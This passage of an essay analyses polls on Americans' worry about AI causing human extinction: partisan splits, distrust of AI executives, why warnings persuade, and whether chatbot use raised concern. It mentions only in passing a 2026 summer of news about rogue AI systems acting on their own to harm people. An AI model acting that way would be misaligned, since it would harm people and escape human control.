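Two other polls found widespread worry nationwide. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on 18 September that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. In the Quinnipiac University Poll at the end of the month, 73% were concerned about human survival. A smaller share, 53%, expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. That share had barely changed since March, over a summer of alarming news, just as daily worry had barely changed in the spring of 2023.

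### Party leaders, technology companies or events?

Trump took his position before the gap appeared, which fits cue-taking. The direction of the change fits less well. In Zaller's polarisation pattern, attentive supporters of each party follow their own leaders. But between 2023 and 2026 concern hardly changed among conservatives and rose by 19 points among liberals, although no Democrat had a platform comparable to the president's.

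Trump may have influenced conservatives even if their level of concern stayed flat, because alarming news could have raised it while his dismissals lowered it. Independents are a rough comparison group, since they have no party leader to follow. In April 2026, Republicans were 10 points more likely than independents to be concerned about AI ending humanity. In September, they were 16 points less likely than independents to call the risks of AI very serious, while Democrats were only 8 points more likely than independents to do so. The two questions differed, but we would expect this pattern if Republicans had discounted news that other people took seriously.

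Another possibility is that Democrats turned against AI because they associate the technology industry with Trump. Several technology executives stood behind Trump at his inauguration in 2025. In early 2026, YouGov found that 29% of Democrats trusted the US government to use technology responsibly, compared with 50% of Republicans. YouGov (2026) also found that Republicans were more likely to trust AI itself. In April, Fox News (2026) found that 53% of Republicans, and 57% of those who identified with Trump's MAGA movement, had a favourable view of AI, while 61% of Democrats had an unfavourable one.

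This probably explains part of the change in Democrats' general opinion of AI, but it doesn't explain the timing of their fear of extinction. In YouGov's April poll, 51% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans expected AI to have negative effects on society, yet the parties gave nearly the same answers on whether it might end humanity. Disliking AI evidently did not make people fear extinction from it. Something later in the year must have had a larger effect, and the obvious candidates are that summer's incidents and the warnings that followed.

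Real incidents could have worried people regardless of party. In support of this, more Americans named AI in answer to the Existential Risk Observatory's unaided question after a summer of stories about rogue systems. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also describes rising worry in Britain, where American party leaders have much less influence. But American conservatives and liberals could read about the same incidents. As with Danish voters and the financial crisis, if events alone had changed people's minds, both sides should have changed their views.

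The best explanation of the American figures is therefore that incidents and warnings raised concern, while people's politics affected how readily they accepted the news. In Zaller's terms, party mattered more at the acceptance step than as a source of the message. A proper test would compare attentive and inattentive people within each party, since attentive Republicans should be the most resistant. The polls by party and ideology in the table don't make that comparison.

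Party only partly decides who worries, since many Republicans do not share the president's enthusiasm for AI. A majority of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 44% wanted to pause its development, compared with 58% of Harris voters. In a poll for *The Economist* in May and June 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 66% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats thought AI was advancing too quickly.

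The parties differ most on what the government should do. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of a probability-based panel, so careless opt-in respondents are less of a problem. In June and July 2026, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI's impact on the country to be negative, but 80% and 58% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Rethink Priorities had found the same kind of difference in April 2023, before the parties had divided over AI. Some of the gap on policy presumably comes from older disagreements about regulation.

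Between the centre's spring and summer surveys, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. Opposition rose at least as much among Republicans as among Democrats, even though building AI was one of the president's priorities. Most respondents took part in both surveys, so changes in who answered can't explain much of the rise. People seem to follow their leaders less when a development might affect their own neighbourhood.

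### Few people trust the heads of AI companies

Many of the most prominent warnings in 2023 and 2026 came from people the public doesn't trust. A Quinnipiac University poll in September 2026 found that 3% of Americans had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21% had some, 29% had not much, and 45% had none.

This was not a new attitude. In July 2023, The Hill reported that 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves.

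This distrust does not necessarily mean that company heads persuaded few people, because many Americans were both distrustful and concerned. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were concerned and 74% were distrustful, which adds up to 147%, so at least 47% must have been both. The same calculation gives at least 58% for the AI Policy Institute's July 2023 poll, in which 76% were concerned about extinction.

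People can distrust someone in general and still believe a particular statement. In the *Politico* poll, about half of Americans said that AI leaders who warned of AI killing humanity believed their own warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing to make AI products seem more powerful or important. If about 50% think the warnings are sincere and only 24% trust the leaders, then at least 26% of Americans think the warnings are sincere but don't trust the leaders. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different polls taken about two weeks apart.

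Distrust might even add to people's concern. Someone who believes AI is dangerous has more reason to worry if they also believe the people building it are reckless.

### Why a distrusted speaker can persuade

A warning is more convincing when the speaker has something to lose by giving it. In an experiment, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams (1966) showed students arguments about how much power prosecutors should have, attributed to either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when arguing that prosecutors should have less power, but was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when arguing that they should have more, which would have been bad for criminals.

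Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken (1978) offered the explanation that people ask themselves why a speaker has taken a position. If the speaker's self-interest, background or wish to please the audience would explain it, people learn little about whether the position is right. If none of these would explain it, they are more likely to conclude that the facts convinced the speaker.

Political messages can work the same way. In a study published in 2017, Adam Berinsky tested corrections of the false rumour that Barack Obama's health reform would create "death panels" to decide which patients deserved care. The most effective came from a Republican politician, who had a political interest in letting the rumour spread.

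Probability theory shows why this is reasonable. A listener should compare how likely the speaker would be to give a warning if the danger were real with how likely they would be to give it anyway:

odds of danger after the warning = odds before × P(warning if there is danger) / P(warning if there is none)

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is seriously dangerous, or odds of 1 to 9. The listener assumes that warnings cost company heads money, so a company head would give one 30% of the time if the danger were real and only 5% of the time if it were not. A warning is then six times as likely if the danger is real, so hearing one raises the odds to 6 to 9, and the listener should now put the chance at 40%.

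Another listener starts from the same 10% but thinks frightening statements are good publicity. This listener assumes that company heads would give such warnings 60% of the time if the danger were real and 50% of the time if it were not. The warning is then only 1.2 times as likely with real danger as without it, so the listener's estimate of the danger rises to 12%.

A listener who considers both accounts equally plausible should end up at about 15%, much nearer to the cynic's figure. So even moderate suspicion can remove most of a warning's effect. This agrees with Robison's experiments, in which suspicion about motives weakened party cues.

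The formula also explains how distrust can make a warning stronger. If people think a company head is greedy, they should be surprised to hear that person say anything that might hurt sales. The effect depends mainly on whether they think the warning really does hurt the company.

AI leaders who warn of extinction are less clearly speaking against their own interests than the criminal in the 1966 experiment was. A company head who says AI could kill everyone is also saying it is powerful, which may attract investors. New rules might burden small competitors more than established firms. Musk signed the pause letter in March 2023, the same month he incorporated xAI, a rival to OpenAI, so a sceptic could easily suspect him of a selfish motive for asking others to stop.

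A company gives up more by calling for a slowdown than by issuing a general warning, at least if it would have to slow down too. The warnings of September 2026 should therefore have been somewhat more convincing than the CAIS statement, which committed its signers to nothing. But people can think a warning is sincere and still mistaken, and *Politico*'s poll measured whether they thought the leaders believed what they were saying, not whether the warnings had changed anyone's mind.

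There is little direct evidence on this question for AI. In the Engagious focus groups, the company heads' warnings did not convince conservatives even though Musk had worked in Trump's administration, so a political connection to the speaker was evidently not enough to persuade them.

Hinton's warning in May 2023 was more likely to overcome suspicion than a warning from any company head, because he had left Google, no longer had a product to promote, and was expressing doubts about the field that had made him famous. If anyone persuaded people across party lines that spring, he is a more plausible candidate than the executives who signed the CAIS statement.

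## Did people react to the chatbots themselves?

People may have tried ChatGPT, or watched a colleague use it, and become worried about where AI was heading without the influence of elites or older fears. This would explain the polls only if chatbots made AI seem more capable and people concluded that more capable AI could be dangerous.

### Users of AI tools were more concerned

In its second poll of April 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons (70% and 69%), so frequent users don't seem to have been more anxious in general.

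But they were probably younger. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans have heard of ChatGPT* (2023) reports that 31% of adults under 30 who knew of ChatGPT had used it for entertainment, compared with 4% of those aged 65 and over. In YouGov's poll, young adults were more concerned than older ones about AI but not about nuclear weapons, so age could produce the same pattern as use. Age probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though. Among adults under 30, 60% were concerned about AI, so if only age mattered, even a group made up entirely of them would not reach 63%.

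Careless answers can't explain all of it either. To turn a true 37% into 63%, about 41% of frequent users would have had to say they were concerned whatever the question:

0.41 + 0.59 × 37% ≈ 63%

The same careless users would have raised concern about nuclear weapons from 69% to about 82%, but YouGov found 70%.

It is harder to rule out that people were concerned about AI before they used it, since someone already fascinated or alarmed by AI had more reason to try it. People who never used AI tools were also less concerned about some other causes of extinction, and chatbot use is unlikely to explain that difference. When YouGov asked about a pause in AI development, frequent users were much less likely than others to say they were unsure. If they were also less often unsure about extinction, part of the gap in concern comes from more of them having an opinion.

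### How much could personal use have added?

Few Americans had used ChatGPT by the time of the April polls. Pew surveyed 10,701 adults from its randomly recruited panel on 13–19 March 2023, and 14% said they had tried it. Suppose that trying it raised concern about extinction by 20 points among these people, which would be a very large effect. The national figure would have risen by:

0.14 × 20 = 2.8 points

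If 14% of people had tried ChatGPT by January 2023, and only their concern changed, it would have had to rise by about 79 points (11 / 0.14) to produce the 11-point rise that Monmouth found between 2015 and January 2023. If fewer people had tried it, the rise among users would have had to be even larger.

Other surveys found more users, but they came later and relied on volunteers. To recruit for an experiment reported in *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024), YouGov asked 34,211 people in Britain about ChatGPT that spring, and 18% had used it. The highest figure comes from the research company Conjointly, which repeatedly surveyed about 500 Americans at a time, as described in *Americans are using AI, but they still don't trust it* (Lee, 2025).

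| Survey | Dates in 2023 | Had used ChatGPT | National effect of a 20-point rise among users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, US | March | 14% | 2.8 points |
| Haslberger and colleagues, Britain | April–May | 18% | 3.6 points |
| Lee, US | June | 29% | 5.8 points |

In YouGov's April poll, 37% of people who never used AI tools were concerned, compared with 46% of all respondents. Using AI tools can therefore account for at most 9 points, even if it caused the entire difference between users and everyone else. This separate limit is looser because respondents could count tools other than chatbots. In Monmouth's January poll, for example, 62% of Americans used voice recognition such as Siri or Alexa at least occasionally.

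### Hearing about ChatGPT from others

Many more people knew about ChatGPT than had tried it. In Pew's March survey, 18% of adults had heard a lot about it and 39% a little, and about 44% had heard of it but not used it. A 10-point rise in concern among this last group would have raised national concern by 4.4 points, more than a 20-point rise among users would have.

It is hard to say which explanation the views of such people would support. Someone whose nephew shows them a poem by ChatGPT is reacting to the technology, even at second hand, but someone who reads a columnist's fears about it may be taking a cue from the columnist.

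In January 2023, Monmouth University found that people who had heard a lot about AI were no more worried about extinction than others, which suggests that news about chatbots was not enough to alarm people. The groups' views did differ on other subjects. Among people who had heard a lot about AI, 45% approved of using facial recognition to monitor people entering public places, compared with 71% of those who had heard nothing. Monmouth's polling director, Patrick Murray, plausibly guessed that people who followed AI knew of cases in which businesses had misused facial recognition.

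This also fits poorly with the idea that people followed elites, since attentive people were more likely to have come across Hawking's and Musk's warnings. But Monmouth's poll came before the pause letter, so it can't show how people responded to that spring's warnings. The timing makes the finding a bigger problem for the chatbot explanation, because ChatGPT had already been out for two months.

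Still, attention to AI may have raised worry more than Monmouth's result suggests. Young adults had heard more about AI than average but were less worried in this poll, which might have cancelled out some of the effect. People who followed AI may also have read both reassuring and alarming articles.

Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) examined the role of news coverage more directly in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*. They repeatedly surveyed a panel of Dutch adults during 2023 and analysed 2,056 news articles that mentioned ChatGPT. They then used the newspapers and websites each person usually read to estimate how much of this coverage that person had seen.

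The share of people who had heard of ChatGPT rose from 56% in January and February to 88% in September and October. People whose usual outlets wrote more about it learned of it sooner. But the tone of the coverage had no measurable effect on whether readers expected ChatGPT to make society better or worse.

That doesn't rule out an effect from warnings about extinction. Dubèl and colleagues did not ask about extinction, and their search would have missed articles about AI that never mentioned ChatGPT. The coverage they found was not especially alarming, and negative sentences became less common in it during the year.

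On a scale from 1 (ChatGPT will make society worse) to 7 (better), the average answer fell slightly, from 3.58 at the start of the year to 3.32 in March and April, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and the pause letter appeared. By July and August it was back to 3.54. A burst of warnings may have briefly lowered the average. The changes could also reflect who answered, because the question went only to people who had heard of ChatGPT, and that group was growing quickly.

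### Did ChatGPT make AI seem more capable?

Jason Jones and Steven Skiena of Stony Brook University asked Americans about artificial general intelligence before and after ChatGPT's release. The university's *What Does the American Public Really Think of AI?* (2024) reports that they surveyed nearly 500 adults in March 2021 and nearly 500 others in April 2023. They asked whether a computer system could ever perform any intellectual task a human can, whether anyone should build such a system, and whether it should have the same rights as a person.

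In 2023, people believed more strongly that such a system was possible and were more firmly against giving it human rights. Both samples weakly favoured building it, with no statistically significant change. These results fit the idea that ChatGPT made AI seem more capable, but not the idea that this made people afraid. If people had concluded that advanced AI might end humanity, they should have become less keen on building it.

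The comparison has a serious weakness, however. Jones and Skiena used Google Surveys in 2021, but Google closed that service in late 2022, so they recruited their second sample through Prolific. Prolific's volunteers were more educated and liberal, and may have been readier to believe in artificial general intelligence regardless of what ChatGPT could do. With about 500 people in each sample, the surveys could also have missed a small fall in support for building it.

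The Sentience Institute's repeated survey is less reassuring. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) compares answers from 2021 and 2023, with 3,500 participants in all, and finds that people felt more threatened by AI in 2023 and that 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. The support for a ban needn't contradict Jones and Skiena, who asked about a machine that could match people rather than surpass them.

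Attitudes toward AI also became more negative in Switzerland. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) reports on two representative surveys of about 1,500 people each, one in early 2022 and one in the summer of 2023. People became less willing to accept AI in four of seven kinds of decision, and wanted more human oversight. All of these comparisons pair a survey from before ChatGPT with one from after the pause letter, so they can't separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of the warnings.

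### An experiment with ChatGPT

Haslberger and colleagues tested whether using a chatbot makes people more afraid of AI. Between 19 and 28 July 2023, they gave 1,041 working-age British adults three tasks: improving a badly written email about a workplace dispute, judging two opposing essays on universal basic income, and answering questions about a difficult text. They encouraged 504 of them, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. Everyone then answered the same questions about AI.

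Before starting, Haslberger and colleagues had registered a prediction that using ChatGPT would make people more negative about AI. It did the opposite.

| Statement | Agreed in the group without ChatGPT | Difference in the group with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 48.8% | −10.2 points |
| The government should limit some uses of AI | 66.6% | −8.3 points |
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 61.7% | +8.8 points |
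| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 48.9% | +7.5 points |

The margin of error on the first difference is about 6 points, so the true fall was probably between 4 and 16 points. If ChatGPT had the same effect on Americans' concern about extinction, its use by 14% of adults would have lowered the national figure by about 1.4 points.

This is much better evidence about cause and effect than YouGov's comparison of users with non-users, because participants were randomly assigned to use ChatGPT or not. It suggests that frequent users in April 2023 were more concerned because of the kind of people they were. But "a serious threat to humanity" can mean less than extinction, and participants gave their opinions right after ChatGPT had helped them with some tedious work. Months of use, or a more unsettling conversation, might have affected them differently.

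The participants weren't complete newcomers either. All of them had ChatGPT accounts, although 23% said they never used them and only 30% used ChatGPT at least weekly. Someone who saw ChatGPT write a convincing poem in December 2022, without knowing software could do this, may have been more alarmed than someone using it to correct an email eight months later. Haslberger and colleagues got similar results after leaving out frequent users, which makes this possibility less likely but doesn't rule it out.

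The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) also cautions that the result comes from an early stage of the technology. It suggests that people may start to feel their own jobs are at risk as AI becomes more powerful and companies use it more.

A small classroom trial had a similar result. *Learning to Prompt in the Classroom to Understand AI Limits* (2023) describes a workshop in which adolescents became less afraid of advances in AI after guided practice with ChatGPT. The organisers had designed the workshop to reduce such fears by teaching the limits of AI, so the result is weak evidence of what teenagers conclude when they explore a chatbot alone.

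### Users and non-users since 2023

By 2025, regular users were much more positive about AI than other people. That June, YouGov found that 51% of Americans who used AI tools at least weekly expected AI to have a positive effect on society, while 27% expected a negative one. Among all adults, the figures were 26% and 47%. Weekly users made up 32% of the sample, so the figures for everyone else must have been about 14% and 56%.

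Gallup's *AI: Major Threat or Just the Next Tech Thing?* found a similar divide when it asked people to choose between two descriptions of AI. 49% called it the latest in a long line of technological advances that people would learn to use, and 49% called it a very different technology that threatened to harm humans and society. Among people who used generative AI every day, 71% chose the more optimistic description, compared with 35% of those who never used it.

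Gallup suggests that acceptance may grow as more people use AI. The experiment in Britain partly supports this, but people who dislike AI also avoid it. In the same survey, 64% of Americans said they planned to resist using AI as long as possible. Many of those who never used it presumably avoided it because they already thought it was harmful.

These results don't directly contradict YouGov's finding from April 2023, because someone can expect AI to benefit society and still worry that AI might end it. Lee's figures show how such attitudes can coexist. Across 14 rounds of Conjointly's survey, ChatGPT users were much more likely than non-users to trust software that uses AI (44% against 20%), but nearly as likely to want governments to pause AI development (59% against 61%).

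Concern also didn't rise as chatbots spread. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* reports that a third of adults used them in 2024 and about half did in February 2026. YouGov found that concern about extinction fell from 46% to 36% between 2023 and 2024, when it should have risen if using chatbots made people fear extinction. In Conjointly's survey, the share who used ChatGPT frequently rose from 11% in June 2023 to 23% in December 2025, while support for a pause fell from 64% to 59%.

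AI use doesn't explain the later split between liberals and conservatives either. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans in June and July 2026 how often they had used AI in the past month. Among both Democrats and Republicans, about a third had used it many times or almost every day, and about a fifth had not used it at all.

The relationship between using AI and worrying about it depends on the fear. Gallup has found that people who often use AI at work are the most worried about losing their jobs to it. In a review of earlier research for GovAI, Dreksler, Law and colleagues conclude that people who understand AI better are often more optimistic, but can be more concerned about certain risks. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup study in which people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful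 about the future, though the fearful people may not be the ones using AI.

Interviewing the same people before and after they start using chatbots would help show whether they react to the chatbots themselves. Faller, Henestrosa and colleagues, in *Human Machine Communication (HMC)*, describe a survey that followed Americans through six rounds between September 2024 and July 2025, but their analysis is still in progress. The survey also began too late to observe anyone's first encounter with ChatGPT in 2022 or 2023.

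People who knew little about AI may have been easier to alarm. *Between AI fear and digital agency* reports an online experiment with 1,800 people in which those who knew less about generative AI saw more risk in it. Seeing AI-generated political content made participants more sensitive to its risks, especially those less familiar with the technology. In the spring of 2023, most Americans had never used a chatbot. Adults under 30 were much more likely than people aged 65 and over to have tried ChatGPT, but Pew Research Center found that general concern about AI rose at least as much among the older group between December 2022 and the summer of 2023.
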